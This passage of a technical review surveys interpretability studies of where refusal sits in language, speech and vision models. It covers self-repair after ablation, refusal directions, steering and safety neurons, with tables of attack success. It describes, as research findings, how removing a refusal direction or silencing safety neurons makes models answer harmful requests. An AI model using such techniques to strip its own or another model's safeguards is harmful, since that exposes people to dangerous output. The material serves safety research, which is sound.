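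Rushing and Nanda estimate that this enlargement accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. How often it occurs also depends on the replacement value. For one head that showed the effect clearly, it occurred on 91% of tokens when they substituted the head's output from other text, 99% when they used its average output and 100% when they used zero. The same effect would widen the gap between the scores for "Sorry" and "Sure" in a model that already favored refusal, which is another reason to distrust a null result from zeroing.

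Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that what looks like repair is often a component doing what it always does. In four chat models, they found one or two neurons that carried a little over half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. They changed the dose on those neurons in steps and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict. For most of them the contribution followed a straight line:

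E = own + γλ

The "own" term is what the direction contributes regardless of the earlier neurons, and γ is how strongly it responds to them. If own = 1 and γ = −2, the direction contributes −1 in the unmodified model, where the dose λ is 1, so it opposes the verdict. It contributes +1 at a dose of 0 and +3 at a dose of −1. A researcher who compared only the intact and ablated models would see a component that opposed the verdict start to support it, even though it follows the same rule at every dose. Ahmad and colleagues call such a direction a counterweight.

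Of the 81 directions, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the response at two others, with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range, whereas a backup that activated only after a failure would stay flat and then jump. This is persuasive for the task they studied, a true-or-false verdict read from a single token. They haven't tested refusal, and they claim linearity only for doses between −1 and +1, a range that zeroing often exceeds. They also put the share due to rescaling at 4.5% at most. That doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier estimate of 30%, since they shifted activations toward a partner prompt rather than deleting them.

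A single removal underestimates a head's importance whether the compensation is always active (a counterweight) or starts only after the removal (a backup). The distinction does matter for claims that a model keeps a reserve system for refusing. The "hydra" features that Prakash and colleagues reported could be counterweights, and so could the amplifier head that contributed more after Frank removed the gate. One removal at one strength isn't enough to distinguish a counterweight from a backup.

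### Lost refusals and broken models

Errors in counting refusals probably don't explain the conflict. Srivastava and Panda searched replies for refusal phrases. This method would count gibberish as a lost refusal and so exaggerate the effect of removing heads, yet they found almost no effect. It could also have missed some harmful answers that began with an apology, but probably not dozens. Zhou and colleagues counted nonsense as a failed attack, so gibberish from a broken model doesn't explain their large effect.

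Ablation results can be seriously misread. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) removed single heads without changing refusal, and found that in one apparent loss of refusal the model was producing gibberish. It also took models that were answering harmful requests and replaced one of their activations with its average on harmful prompts. Refusal returned on at least 97% of the prompts, but the average from harmless prompts restored it just as often. The restored refusal therefore doesn't show that the activation carried a signal of harm, because disturbing the model at that point was enough, whatever the replacement contained.

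Some studies measure refusal without checking the model's answers. In *When Thinking Backfires*, removing attention heads lowered a classifier's estimate of refusal, which was based on the model's activations at the end of its empty reasoning section. This shows that the internal refusal signal weakened, but not whether the model went on to answer.

A judge model helps measure refusal only if it detects refusals. Nguyen and colleagues searched for refusal phrases and found that their supervised Gemma-2-9B declined 36% of harmless prompts, but the rate was 0% when measured with Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 detects harmful content, and a polite refusal to answer a harmless question contains none.

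Small changes may also be noise. When Nguyen and colleagues ran their preference-trained Gemma model twice under the same settings, 18 of 256 harmless prompts, or 7%, went from refusal to compliance. In Srivastava and Panda's experiment, one lost refusal made up 2% to 3% of the total.

### The same test on different models

The age of the models does not seem to explain the conflict. Llama-2-7b-chat dates from 2023, but so does Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, one of the three models that kept refusing with twenty heads removed.

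Models can respond differently to the same test. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) applied the same procedure for removing attention heads to three fine-tuned models that refuse both harmful questions and questions they can't answer. Removing the heads specific to missing knowledge generally weakened the internal signal for missing knowledge, usually more than removing random heads did. In the Gemma model, removing them also raised the signal on harmful prompts. The effects on Gemma were weaker in other tests too, which suggests that its refusals are spread over more parts of the model.

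Separating the effect of training from the effect of the model requires training the same model in several ways. Nguyen and colleagues compared three training methods on base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, keeping the training settings as similar as they could. The data differed somewhat. Supervised and reasoning-based training used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while preference training, which requires pairs of better and worse replies, used 11,179 prompts.

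They then replaced a component's activations on a harmful prompt with those from a harmless one and measured how far the model moved from a refusal opening toward a compliant one. A score of 1 means it moved all the way. A negative score means it moved further toward refusal, so the component normally works against refusing.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | One attention head dominates (−0.33) | Similar effects from heads and MLPs | MLPs dominate |
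| Reasoning-based | One MLP dominates (+0.90) | Uneven, mostly MLPs (−0.44 to +0.25) | MLPs dominate, the strongest opposing refusal (−0.36) |
| Preference | Spread over MLPs | Similar effects from heads and MLPs | MLPs dominate (+0.48, against +0.19 for the top head) |

Only one of the nine models depends mainly on an attention head, and that head suppresses refusal, so removing it should make the model refuse more. Someone who tested only heads would conclude that refusal is localized in one version of Llama and absent from Qwen's heads, and would be misled about where Qwen's refusals come from.

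Nguyen and colleagues found that every component they tested in the supervised and preference-trained Gemma models scored between +0.24 and +0.47, so it makes little sense to single out a top head. The rankings also changed considerably when they resampled the prompts. The average rank correlation was about 0.4 for these two models and 0.93 for the reasoning-based one. Two careful studies of the same Gemma model could therefore list different heads as important simply because they used different prompts.

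Nguyen and colleagues compared components only in the five layers with the largest effects, which came late in the network. A head that detects harm early, like many of those that Zhou and colleagues found, would therefore not appear in the table.

Steering also harmed some models more than others. Adding the refusal direction to Llama damaged its general ability. At a moderate strength, accuracy on a set of exam questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5% after supervised training, from 31.5% to 24.5% after reasoning-based training and from 28.5% to 11.5% after preference training. At twice that strength, it was between 0% and 4%. Steering made Gemma safer and hardly changed its accuracy. In the version with reasoning-based training, attack success fell by 18.8 percentage points when Nguyen and colleagues steered the layers where the refusal direction was largest, but by only 5.8 points when they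 steered the layers that had mattered most in the replacement test. In Qwen after supervised training, the same two interventions reduced attack success by 28.2 and 10.8 points, but the more effective one also destroyed the model's exam accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues found that steering a single head was unreliable wherever they tried it. It barely changed the supervised Gemma model's behavior, which they attribute to self-repair, although changing one component might also have little effect, without any repair, in a model whose components all have similar effects. The supervised Llama model began repeating single words or the user's question, so they couldn't measure its safety. They did not try steering a single head in Qwen, whose heads had very little effect.

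This comparison shows that the same base model can come out of training with a dominant head, a dominant MLP or neither, so there is no single answer to where refusal sits in language models in general. It can't establish a rule about what each training method does, because it covers only one model size per family and one safety dataset. Supervised training produced a different arrangement in each of the three base models.

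### What a fair test would look like

A test that could settle this disagreement would apply one protocol to several base models, each trained in more than one way. It would choose components on one set of prompts and test them on another, as Epifantsev and colleagues did when they looked for the heads that help a model pick an answer letter. They also replaced the heads' outputs with zero and, separately, with an average, and compared the results with those for random heads from the same layers. A refusal study should do at least this and also report the dose for each replacement.

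A single random direction is an unreliable control. In Kwon's experiment, adding a harm direction restored refusal on 48% of prompts, while adding a random direction restored it on 14% on average. But the rates for the 24 random directions ranged from 0% to 60%, so testing only one of them could have reversed the conclusion.

Eswar and colleagues recommend reporting whether the chosen components are sufficient, whether random components from the same layers are insufficient, how much the edit reduces general ability, and whether the result holds in other architectures. They don't include necessity, the property in dispute here. To test necessity in a model with backup components, a researcher has to remove the most important components, rank the remaining ones again in the altered model, remove the new top-ranked ones, and repeat. Srivastava and Panda instead worked down a list drawn up beforehand,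 which can miss a component that becomes important only after another is removed.

At each step, people or a validated judge should read complete answers and sort them into refusals, harmful answers, evasions and nonsense. The researcher should also test the model's ordinary abilities, and run the unmodified model several times to measure how much its refusals vary between runs.

If refusal depends on a few irreplaceable parts, the first removal should end it whatever sensible value replaces them, and removing random parts should not. If those parts have backups, the first removal should have little effect, and a later one should end refusal while the model can still answer ordinary questions. If refusal is spread thinly across many parts, it should fade gradually, and removing the chosen parts should reduce it only slightly more than removing random ones until the model starts to break down.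 Two versions of the same base model could well behave differently, so each version's results have to be reported separately.

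## The case that images, video and speech use the text model's refusal mechanism

Most multimodal models contain a language model, the backbone, that already refused harmful text before an encoder was attached. As D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini point out in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), unsafe images and videos are much harder to collect than unsafe text, so these models get little safety training beyond what the backbone already had. If such a model declines a spoken request for malware, the simplest explanation is that the projector turned the speech into vectors that the backbone processes much like text, and these triggered its existing refusal mechanism.

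If text, images, video and speech share a refusal mechanism, a refusal direction found with text alone should also control refusals of speech and images, whether researchers remove it or add it. The encoder and projector should matter only because they carry the content of the request. A model could still refuse harmful images less reliably than harmful text, because the shared mechanism may receive a weaker signal from images.

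### Removing the direction from speech models

The most direct evidence comes from speech. Foo and Lee took harmful requests from three text benchmarks and paired each with a harmless question on the same topic, such as how security teams contain malware. They used a text-to-speech system to turn both into audio, which gave 588 pairs covering 14 categories of harm. They then fitted a refusal direction on ten categories and tested it on the other four.

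They removed the direction at one place at a time, either at the projector, where the audio enters the backbone, or at one of the backbone's layers, and measured the change in the first-token margin. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction at a middle layer changed the margin by −7.10, while removing the equivalent direction at the projector changed it by −0.013. The margin is logarithmic, so the first removal cut the odds of a refusal opener by a factor of about 1,200 and the second cut them by about 1%.

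Removing one direction at the projector might remove too little, so Foo and Lee also removed 16 dimensions there at once. This changed the margin by −0.14, about 2% of the effect in the backbone. Setting the encoder's whole output to zero lowered the margin by 4.7 in a small test on 16 clips, so the audio still mattered. Most likely, the projector passes on the words and the backbone identifies them as harmful. But the tests at the projector can't rule out a harm signal spread over many dimensions or tied to particular moments in the clip.

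The same contrast appeared in three other models:

| Model | Change in margin, direction removed where audio enters | Change in margin, direction removed in the backbone | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | −0.013 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | −0.004 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | +0.40 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | −0.07 | −6.03 | 0% |

A fifth model, Audio Flamingo 3, also depended most on the backbone, but Foo and Lee fitted and tested its direction on the same 41 prompts, so the size of its effect can't be compared with the other four models' effects. Audio Flamingo 3 refused only 68% of harmful spoken requests to begin with, and Voxtral only 60%.

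In DeSTA2.5, removing the direction turned no refusals into harmful answers, so there is no behavioral evidence that its refusals of speech depend on that direction. But DeSTA2.5 is also the model in which speech is most certain to use the text model's refusal mechanism, because its text model is frozen. So if removing the direction doesn't change a model's written answers, that is only weak evidence against a shared mechanism.

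### Moving a direction between text and speech

Refusal of speech depends on the backbone, but training on audio could have built a second refusal mechanism in the same layers as the one learned from text. To test this, Foo and Lee gave Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone the same prompts in written form, bypassing the speech encoder, and fitted a direction to the resulting activations. They then removed this text direction while the model processed speech.

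The text direction reproduced 99% of the effect of the direction fitted on speech, and the speech direction reproduced 73% of the text direction's effect on written prompts. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.76.

The 99% is more informative when combined with the similarity of 0.76. Suppose that harmful and harmless speech differ on average by a vector of length 10. Then 7.6 of that length lies along the text direction, and the part at right angles to it has length √(10² − 7.6²), or about 6.5. Removing the text direction leaves that second part in place, yet it lowers the margin almost as much as removing the whole difference. Most of what is specific to speech in this difference therefore seems to have little influence on whether the model refuses. The lower figure for the reverse test suggests that refusals of text also depend on something that the speech direction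 doesn't capture.

Every clip was a word-for-word reading of a written prompt, so the shared wording might explain the transfer. To check this, Foo and Lee heavily reworded some prompts and tested 47 of the new clips with a direction fitted on other pairs. The effect was still 75% as large as with the original wording. The backbone may still be reconstructing something like a transcript and treating it as text. Speech would then still share the text model's refusal mechanism, but the claim would hold only for harm that a speaker puts into words. The experiments used only synthetic voices and did not test harm conveyed by tone or background sounds.

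Prompt style is a more serious problem. The text direction came from the same prompts as the speech direction, so both could reflect the difference in style described earlier. Refitting the speech direction with naturally worded harmless prompts cut its effect in the middle of the backbone from −7.10 to −1.79. Foo and Lee also fitted eight directions that separated one set of harmless prompts from another. These moved the margin by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most, slightly more than the refitted harm direction did. The 99% and 73% figures describe the original directions, so it is still unknown how well the part specific to harm transfers.

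Foo and Lee tested transfer only in Qwen2.5-Omni, which may also be a favorable case. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) notes that this model passes the encoder's output to the backbone without compressing it, so speech and text occupy overlapping regions of the backbone's input space. Transfer could be weaker in a model whose projector changes the audio features more.

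### When steering with speech backfires

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering methods developed for text models fail on speech, and attributes this to a large gap between how models represent text and speech. This seems to contradict the sharing view, but the researchers had recomputed the failed vectors from spoken prompts rather than taking them from text.

Lin and colleagues built one of these vectors by subtracting the average activation on harmful speech from the average on safe speech. This harmful-to-safe vector is the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues with its sign reversed. Adding it moves a prompt's activations toward those of safe prompts, so if speech works like text, the model should refuse less. A second vector pointed from harmful requests the model had answered to those it had refused. They derived a third from a written refusal. The table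 shows attack success on spoken harmful questions when they added each vector.

| Model | No steering | Harmful-to-safe vector | Answered-to-refused vector | Refusal-text vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6% | 84.0% | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6% | 72.4% | 30.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0% | 58.8% | 52.3% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2% | 62.8% | 15.2% | 5.2% |
| Voxtral | 34.0% | 50.8% | 26.8% | 30.0% |

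The harmful-to-safe vector made all five models answer more harmful questions, as we would expect from its reversed sign. Lin and colleagues instead describe the vector as a noisy perturbation, but noise would be unlikely to push all five models the same way. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) similarly found, across six models, that steering vectors reduced attack success more the more closely they pointed along the refusal direction, and increased it when they pointed the opposite way. One of Lin and colleagues' results doesn't fit this account, because the harmful-to-safe vector lowered Qwen2-Audio's attack success from 49% to 39% on a separate set of audio jailbreaks.

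The answered-to-refused vector is harder to explain under the sharing view. It should point toward refusal, but adding it raised attack success in four of the five models. Lin and colleagues computed it from 100 harmful prompts. If a model answers very few of them, the average for answered prompts comes from only a few examples and may mostly reflect their topics. This might explain the result in Qwen3-Omni, but not in Qwen2-Audio, which answered about half of the harmful questions in the main test. The failure is still good evidence that a difference between averages on speech can miss whatever controls refusal.

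Their evidence for a gap between text and speech is less persuasive. They used centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of activations are arranged, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same arrangement). Harmful and safe prompts scored 0.67 when written and 0.06 when spoken. Both scores compare harmful with safe prompts within one modality, so neither measures how far speech is from text. It is also not obvious why a clear separation between harmful and safe speech would make it harder to find a direction between them.

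The refusal-text vector worked much better. Lin and colleagues left each spoken request unchanged, added a sentence such as "I cannot assist with that" to the written part of the prompt, and measured how the average activation changed. They then removed the components of this change that were also prominent on safe prompts. Adding the resulting vector lowered attack success in all five models, although by only 4 points in Voxtral.

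This result alone is weak evidence about how speech normally triggers refusal, because a strong enough push toward refusal would presumably make a model refuse anything. Stronger evidence is that the effect was selective. Lin and colleagues added the same vector to every prompt, and in Qwen2.5-Omni, attack success fell by about 11 points while the model still refused fewer than 1% of safe spoken questions. The same vector can affect harmful and safe speech so differently only if the model already represents them differently in a way that affects refusal. Written and spoken requests seem to share at least the late part of the process described earlier, in which the model turns a refusal signal into words.

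### Images that all seem to point toward refusal

D'Incà and colleagues tested whether refusal directions computed from text also work on images. They computed each direction from written instructions, starting with about 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones. They then gave three vision models safe and unsafe images to caption, while amplifying whatever each prompt's activation h already contained along the text direction r:

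h' = h + α(h·r)r

With α set to 1, this doubles the projection of h on r. A positive projection moves the model toward refusing, and a negative one toward answering. At the great majority of layers, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones. The researchers computed r without images, so unsafe images must share something with harmful text along that direction.

The amplification also made the models refuse many safe images, and at one layer in Gemma 3 the refusal rate on them reached 96.4%. D'Incà and colleagues traced this to the activation at the end of the prompt, which has a large component that is present for any image and happens to point toward refusal.

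For example, suppose an image in the prompt adds 10 to the projection on r, unsafe content adds another 1, and safe content subtracts 1. An unsafe image then has a projection of 11 and a safe one has 9. Doubling these projections adds 11 to one and 9 to the other, so both move far toward refusal, mostly because the prompt contains an image.

The remedy is to estimate that component with images that have no content. D'Incà and colleagues used plain images in random colors, averaged the activations they produced, and subtracted this average μ from the activation for each real image:

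h_c = h − μ

In the example, subtracting 10 leaves +1 for the unsafe image and −1 for the safe one. The sign of the projection now matches the content, so a rule that steers only images with a positive projection will not steer the safe image. Eight colored images worked nearly as well as 128.

Re-centering doesn't add information. The two projections in the example are 2 apart before and after the subtraction. D'Incà and colleagues measured separation by comparing the average cosine similarity with r for unsafe and safe images. The separation rose after re-centering, partly because cosine similarity divides by the length of the vector, and subtracting a large shared component shortens the vectors. The models' replies are better evidence, and the next table shows refusal rates when the researchers steered only images with a positive projection, with and without re-centering.

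| Model | Safe images, not re-centered | Safe images, re-centered | Unsafe images, not re-centered | Unsafe images, re-centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4.0% | 1.3% | 26.4% | 43.3% |
| Molmo2 | 99.2% | 7.3% | 97.1% | 68.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 63.9% | 10.3% | 72.8% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.8% | 2.2% | 97.9% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 5.3% | 0.6% | 66.4% | 51.1% |

Steering made Molmo2 refuse almost every image without re-centering. After re-centering, steering with a direction taken entirely from text made it refuse 68% of unsafe images and 7% of safe ones. In some models, re-centering also reduces refusals of unsafe images. Qwen3-VL, for example, refused about a fifth fewer of them.

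The approach also raised refusal of harmful video clips, from 29% to 88% in Qwen3-VL but only from 5% to 12% in InternVL 3.5. It even had some effect in LLaVA-1.5, an older vision model whose backbone refused only a third of the harmful written instructions. Without the intervention, LLaVA-1.5 refused almost no unsafe images, as one would expect if it had inherited a weak refusal mechanism from its backbone.

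These experiments establish less than Foo and Lee's, because D'Incà and colleagues added the text direction and never removed it. In the version with re-centering, the size of the push doesn't depend on how strongly an image projects onto r. The text direction is used first to choose which images to steer, and then to steer them. The results therefore show that an image's harmfulness can be decoded along the text direction and that pushing along it produces a refusal, but not that the unmodified models use it to refuse images. Those models refused at most 23% of the unsafe images. Captioning is also an ambiguous test, since describing a violent picture is not always harmful.

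### How much of the direction is shared

If images used exactly the same refusal mechanism as text, a direction computed from text should account for most of an image's effect on refusal. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts with and without an image and averaged the change in activations at three depths in each of five vision models. They compared this average change with a direction computed from written prompts that each model had refused or answered.

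The text direction and the image shift had an average cosine similarity of 0.35, with a range of 0.17 to 0.65. Chance would give a value close to zero. The similarity was positive in all 15 cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because each model supplied three cases, so they are not independent. At a similarity of 0.35, the text direction accounts for only about 12% of the image shift's squared length. It is unsurprising that most of the shift is in other directions, since the model also has to represent what the image shows.

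Both directions in this comparison run from refusal toward compliance, so adding an image tended to move a harmful prompt away from refusal. This is compatible with D'Incà and colleagues' finding that image activations lie on the refusal side, because an activation can have a positive projection that is still smaller than it would be without the image. In the earlier example, an unsafe image had a projection of 11. If the same request in text alone had a projection of 14, the image would have moved the model toward compliance while leaving it on the refusal side of zero. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) likewise reports that non-text inputs shift activations away from the text model's refusal direction.

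Yin and colleagues also tested whether the text direction changes the models' replies to image jailbreaks. Correcting the activations along this direction raised refusals from 41% to 56% on FigStep, which puts harmful instructions into images as text, and from 31% to 50% on HADES, which uses harmful pictures. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. However, the researchers counted refusals from the first words of each reply. When they used a judge model to recheck a related correction based on the image shift, the average gain shrank from 41 percentage points to 8, mainly because the judge counted many uncorrected replies as refusals. The gains from the text direction could shrink in the same way.

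### Neurons shared by text, images and audio

A direction can be the same for every modality even if different components write to it. In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for shared components. They compared harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-Omni and VITA-1.5, using text alone, text with an image, and text with audio. For each form, they listed the neurons (entries inside an MLP) that were especially influential on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. The neurons on all three lists made up the shared set.

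They first silenced each list separately and tested the model on prompts of the matching form. Silencing the text list raised attack success on text prompts from 1.8% to 28.8% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 10.0% to 58.4% in VITA-1.5. The image and audio lists also had large effects on their own kinds of prompt. The researchers then silenced only the shared set:

| Model | Prompts | Unmodified | Random neurons silenced | Shared neurons silenced |
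|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | All combinations of text, image and audio | 29.1% | 30.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Text with image | 29.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% |
| VITA-1.5 | All combinations of text, image and audio | 27.7% | 28.3% | 46.5% |
| VITA-1.5 | Text with image | 33.7% | 34.5% | 50.5% |

Silencing the shared neurons hardly changed either model's accuracy on a general test of image and audio understanding, so the models had not simply broken down.

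Yu and colleagues used the same image prompts to test the full image list and the shared neurons, which are also on the text and audio lists. Silencing the full image list raised attack success by 29.4 points in Qwen2.5-Omni and 17.7 points in VITA-1.5. Silencing only the shared neurons raised it by 22.4 and 16.8 points, or about 76% and 95% as much, so they accounted for most of the image list's effect on safety. This is some of the best evidence that text and images share a refusal mechanism, because it comes from removing components and measuring complete answers.

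The method Yu and colleagues used to find the neurons may overstate the overlap. They added the same written instruction to every harmful prompt, telling the model that the request was unsafe and that it should refuse, but left the harmless prompts unchanged. They did this because jailbreak prompts might otherwise suppress the response they wanted to locate. However, a neuron that responds to the written instruction would appear on all three lists, whether or not it responds to harmful images or sounds. The harmful prompts in the three forms also came from the same underlying requests, so neurons that respond to particular topics could overlap too.

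This problem affects the silencing results less, because the researchers used the instruction only to find the neurons. The results show that the shared neurons help the models stay safe on prompts with images. But those prompts also contained text, and the neurons could have been responding to that. The random neurons are also a weak control, because most of them would have been less active than neurons chosen for their influence. A stricter test would silence equally active neurons with no apparent connection to safety.

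It would also help to run a neuron version of Foo and Lee's transfer test, finding safety neurons using text alone and then silencing them while the model processes harmful images with neutral captions. The closest result so far involves the shared neurons that Yu and colleagues found without using video. Strengthening those neurons lowered attack success on video prompts.

Even if Yu and colleagues interpret the shared neurons correctly, those neurons are not the whole mechanism, because about half or more of the attacks still failed in every test when all of them were silenced. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) takes a different but compatible approach, which Yu and colleagues describe as extracting one refusal direction common to several modalities and steering along it. The evidence from neurons is also disputed, since Li and colleagues found almost no visual safety neurons.

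## The case that harmful images have no comparably localized mechanism

Yu and colleagues reported neurons that help a model refuse harmful text, images and audio alike. Li and colleagues searched ten vision models and reported about a hundred neurons in each that make a large difference to whether it refuses harmful text, but found almost no neurons that matter for harmful images. They claim only that the response to harmful images isn't concentrated in a few neurons, not that models ignore those images.

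Part of this disagreement concerns what the models were responding to, since Yu and colleagues' image prompts also contained text.

### Separating the picture from the question

If a picture of a gun comes with a question about using it in a crime, we learn little about the image's effect from a refusal, because the question alone could have caused it. *VLSBench* (2024) calls this problem visual safety information leakage and gives examples from existing benchmarks. A model could do well on such prompts without using the image.

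Li and colleagues therefore paired every image in their first benchmark, which they used to search for neurons, with the same neutral question, asking the model to list the steps for the activity shown. Only the image then determines whether the model should refuse or answer. From 21,211 harmful images, they kept 2,417 that judge models rated as clearly harmful and as showing an activity with steps, and they added the same number of safe images.

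A second benchmark, used to measure what the neurons do, contains 472 harmful requests. Each has 24 versions, which combine three questions with eight image conditions. The question is the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question or the neutral one. The image conditions include no image, a blank image, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture and the request written out as an image. The benchmark's images come from different sources than those in the first, so a neuron that matters on both is unlikely to be reacting to a quirk of one collection.

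However, the choice of requests favors text. Li and colleagues kept a request only if at least eight of the ten models refused it as text, and they did not filter the pictures the same way. They acknowledge that their conclusions apply only to requests that models reliably refuse as text.

### A search in three rounds

Li and colleagues first used a simple classifier to shortlist neurons whose activity differed between harmful prompts that the model refused and safe prompts that it answered. Some of these neurons may respond only to weapons or drugs, since the two groups of prompts also differ in content. The researchers therefore replaced each shortlisted neuron's value with its average on safe prompts and measured how much less likely the model became to open with a refusal. They kept a neuron only if its effect clearly exceeded the effects of 300 neurons from outside the shortlist.

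They then silenced all the neurons they had confirmed and repeated the search in the altered model, for up to three rounds. This is close to the repeated removal and re-ranking needed to test for backup components. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76, 22 and 7 text neurons in the three rounds. Across the ten models, the first round accounted for 38% to 78% of the eventual total.

Li and colleagues regard the neurons found in later rounds as backups that self-repair had hidden. Some probably are, but others may not have been tested in the first round. Each round tested only a fixed number of shortlisted neurons, so setting aside the 76 confirmed ones made room for new candidates.

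### What the search found

Li and colleagues found between 48 and 130 text neurons in each of the seven models they tested, with an average of 88. Removing these neurons lowered refusal of similar harmful prompts by 9 to 33 percentage points and hardly changed exam scores. For images, they searched one more part of each layer than they had for text, but found only 0 to 9 neurons per model, 40 in total.

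On the second benchmark, when the question itself was harmful, removing the text neurons lowered refusal by 43 points on average, while removing the visual neurons changed it by about 1 point. The table shows the results for the neutral question with a harmful picture.

| Model | Text neurons | Visual neurons | Refusal before removal | Change, text neurons removed | Change, visual neurons removed |
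|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | 62.1% | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | 56.3% | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | 89.2% | −14.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 1 | 88.7% | −25.6 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | 93.4% | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 8 | 50.8% | −9.2 | +5.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 5 | 57.8% | −13.6 | −2.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | 55.4% | −24.3 | −6.9 |
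| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 0 | 89.1% | −26.4 | n/a |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | 10.4% | +0.2 | n/a |

Removing the text neurons lowered refusal of harmful pictures by 20 points on average, even though the question gave no hint of harm. This supports the view that images trigger part of the text model's refusal mechanism. Comparing this drop with the 43-point drop for harmful questions exaggerates the contrast between text and images, because the models initially refused 92% of the harmful questions and only 65% of the harmful pictures. The text neurons therefore account for roughly 47% of the refusals of harmful questions and 30% of the refusals of harmful pictures.

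With those neurons removed, the models still refused about 49% of the harmful questions and 46% of the harmful pictures. So although the text neurons are important, text refusal is not fully localized in them either.

Removing the visual neurons did lower refusal on the kind of images that Li and colleagues had used to find them. On held-out images from the first benchmark, refusal fell in all eight models that had visual neurons, by a median of 17 points. Removing the text neurons from those eight models lowered refusal on held-out text by the same median. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing a single neuron lowered refusal by 40 points on the first benchmark's images but raised refusal of harmful pictures by 6.8 points on the second benchmark.

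A response that depends this much on one neuron is localized. Li and colleagues suggest that the visual neurons respond to surface features of the first benchmark, where 82.5% of the harmful images came from one dataset. If so, these models may have several narrow triggers for particular kinds of picture but no general one. Testing this would require repeating the search on several image collections and comparing the neurons each search finds.

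The two models with no visual neurons need different explanations. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused only 5.7% of the harmful images in the search, so there were hardly any refusals to explain. Gemma-4-31B refused more than 90% of them, yet none of its neurons passed the test. It is the clearest example of a model that reliably refuses harmful images without depending on any one neuron. Both models' developers released them as natively multimodal, so training on images from the start evidently doesn't guarantee a localized visual mechanism.

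The search may also have missed neurons because it measured refusal by the probability that the reply would open like one of 17 stock refusal phrases. A refusal that starts by describing the picture would not register. The measure also seems to have picked up some text neurons that control wording more than the decision to refuse. When Li and colleagues removed the text neurons from Qwen3.5-9B and gave it the 472 written requests, refusals fell only 9% as much by a judge model's count as by a phrase search. The model had mostly stopped using the stock phrases but still refused in other words. In Qwen3-VL-2B the two measures fell by similar amounts. The main results all use the judge, so this problem affects which neurons the search found more than it affects the size of the reported effects.

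### Refusal follows readable text

The unmodified models' replies give a simpler reason to think that text dominates. Li and colleagues compared harmful pictures with images that contained the harmful request as text. The table shows refusal rates with the neutral question and with an unrelated harmless one.

| Model | Neutral question, harmful picture | Neutral question, written request in image | Unrelated question, harmful picture | Unrelated question, written request in image |
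|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.1% | 78.8% | 18.6% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.3% | 72.3% | 41.6% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.2% | 95.1% | 25.4% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.7% | 97.6% | 24.8% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.4% | 100.0% | 17.5% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50.8% | 93.9% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 57.8% | 89.2% | 5.5% | 19.4% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.4% | 87.1% | 8.4% | 18.3% |
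| Gemma-4-31B | 89.1% | 99.5% | 17.4% | 32.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 10.4% | 61.7% | 3.5% | 11.7% |

With the neutral question, all ten models refused the written requests more often than the pictures (88% versus 65% on average). With the unrelated question, eight of the ten did. Li and colleagues conclude that the models read the words in the image and then treat them much like words in a prompt.

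That is probably right, but a written request is also more explicit than a picture. A sentence can ask for instructions to make a particular weapon, while a model shown only a picture of the weapon has to infer what the user wants. A fairer comparison would use pictures and sentences that people judge to be equally clear about harmful intent.

Some refusals of harmful pictures also have nothing to do with harm. Without an image, the models refused 2.6% of the unrelated harmless questions on average. Adding a harmless photograph raised this to 13.9%, and adding a harmful picture instead raised it only to 18.0%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B the rates were 18.4% with harmless pictures and 18.6% with harmful ones. The published tables don't give the refusal rate for the neutral question with a harmless photograph, so it isn't clear how much of the 65% is a response to what the pictures show.

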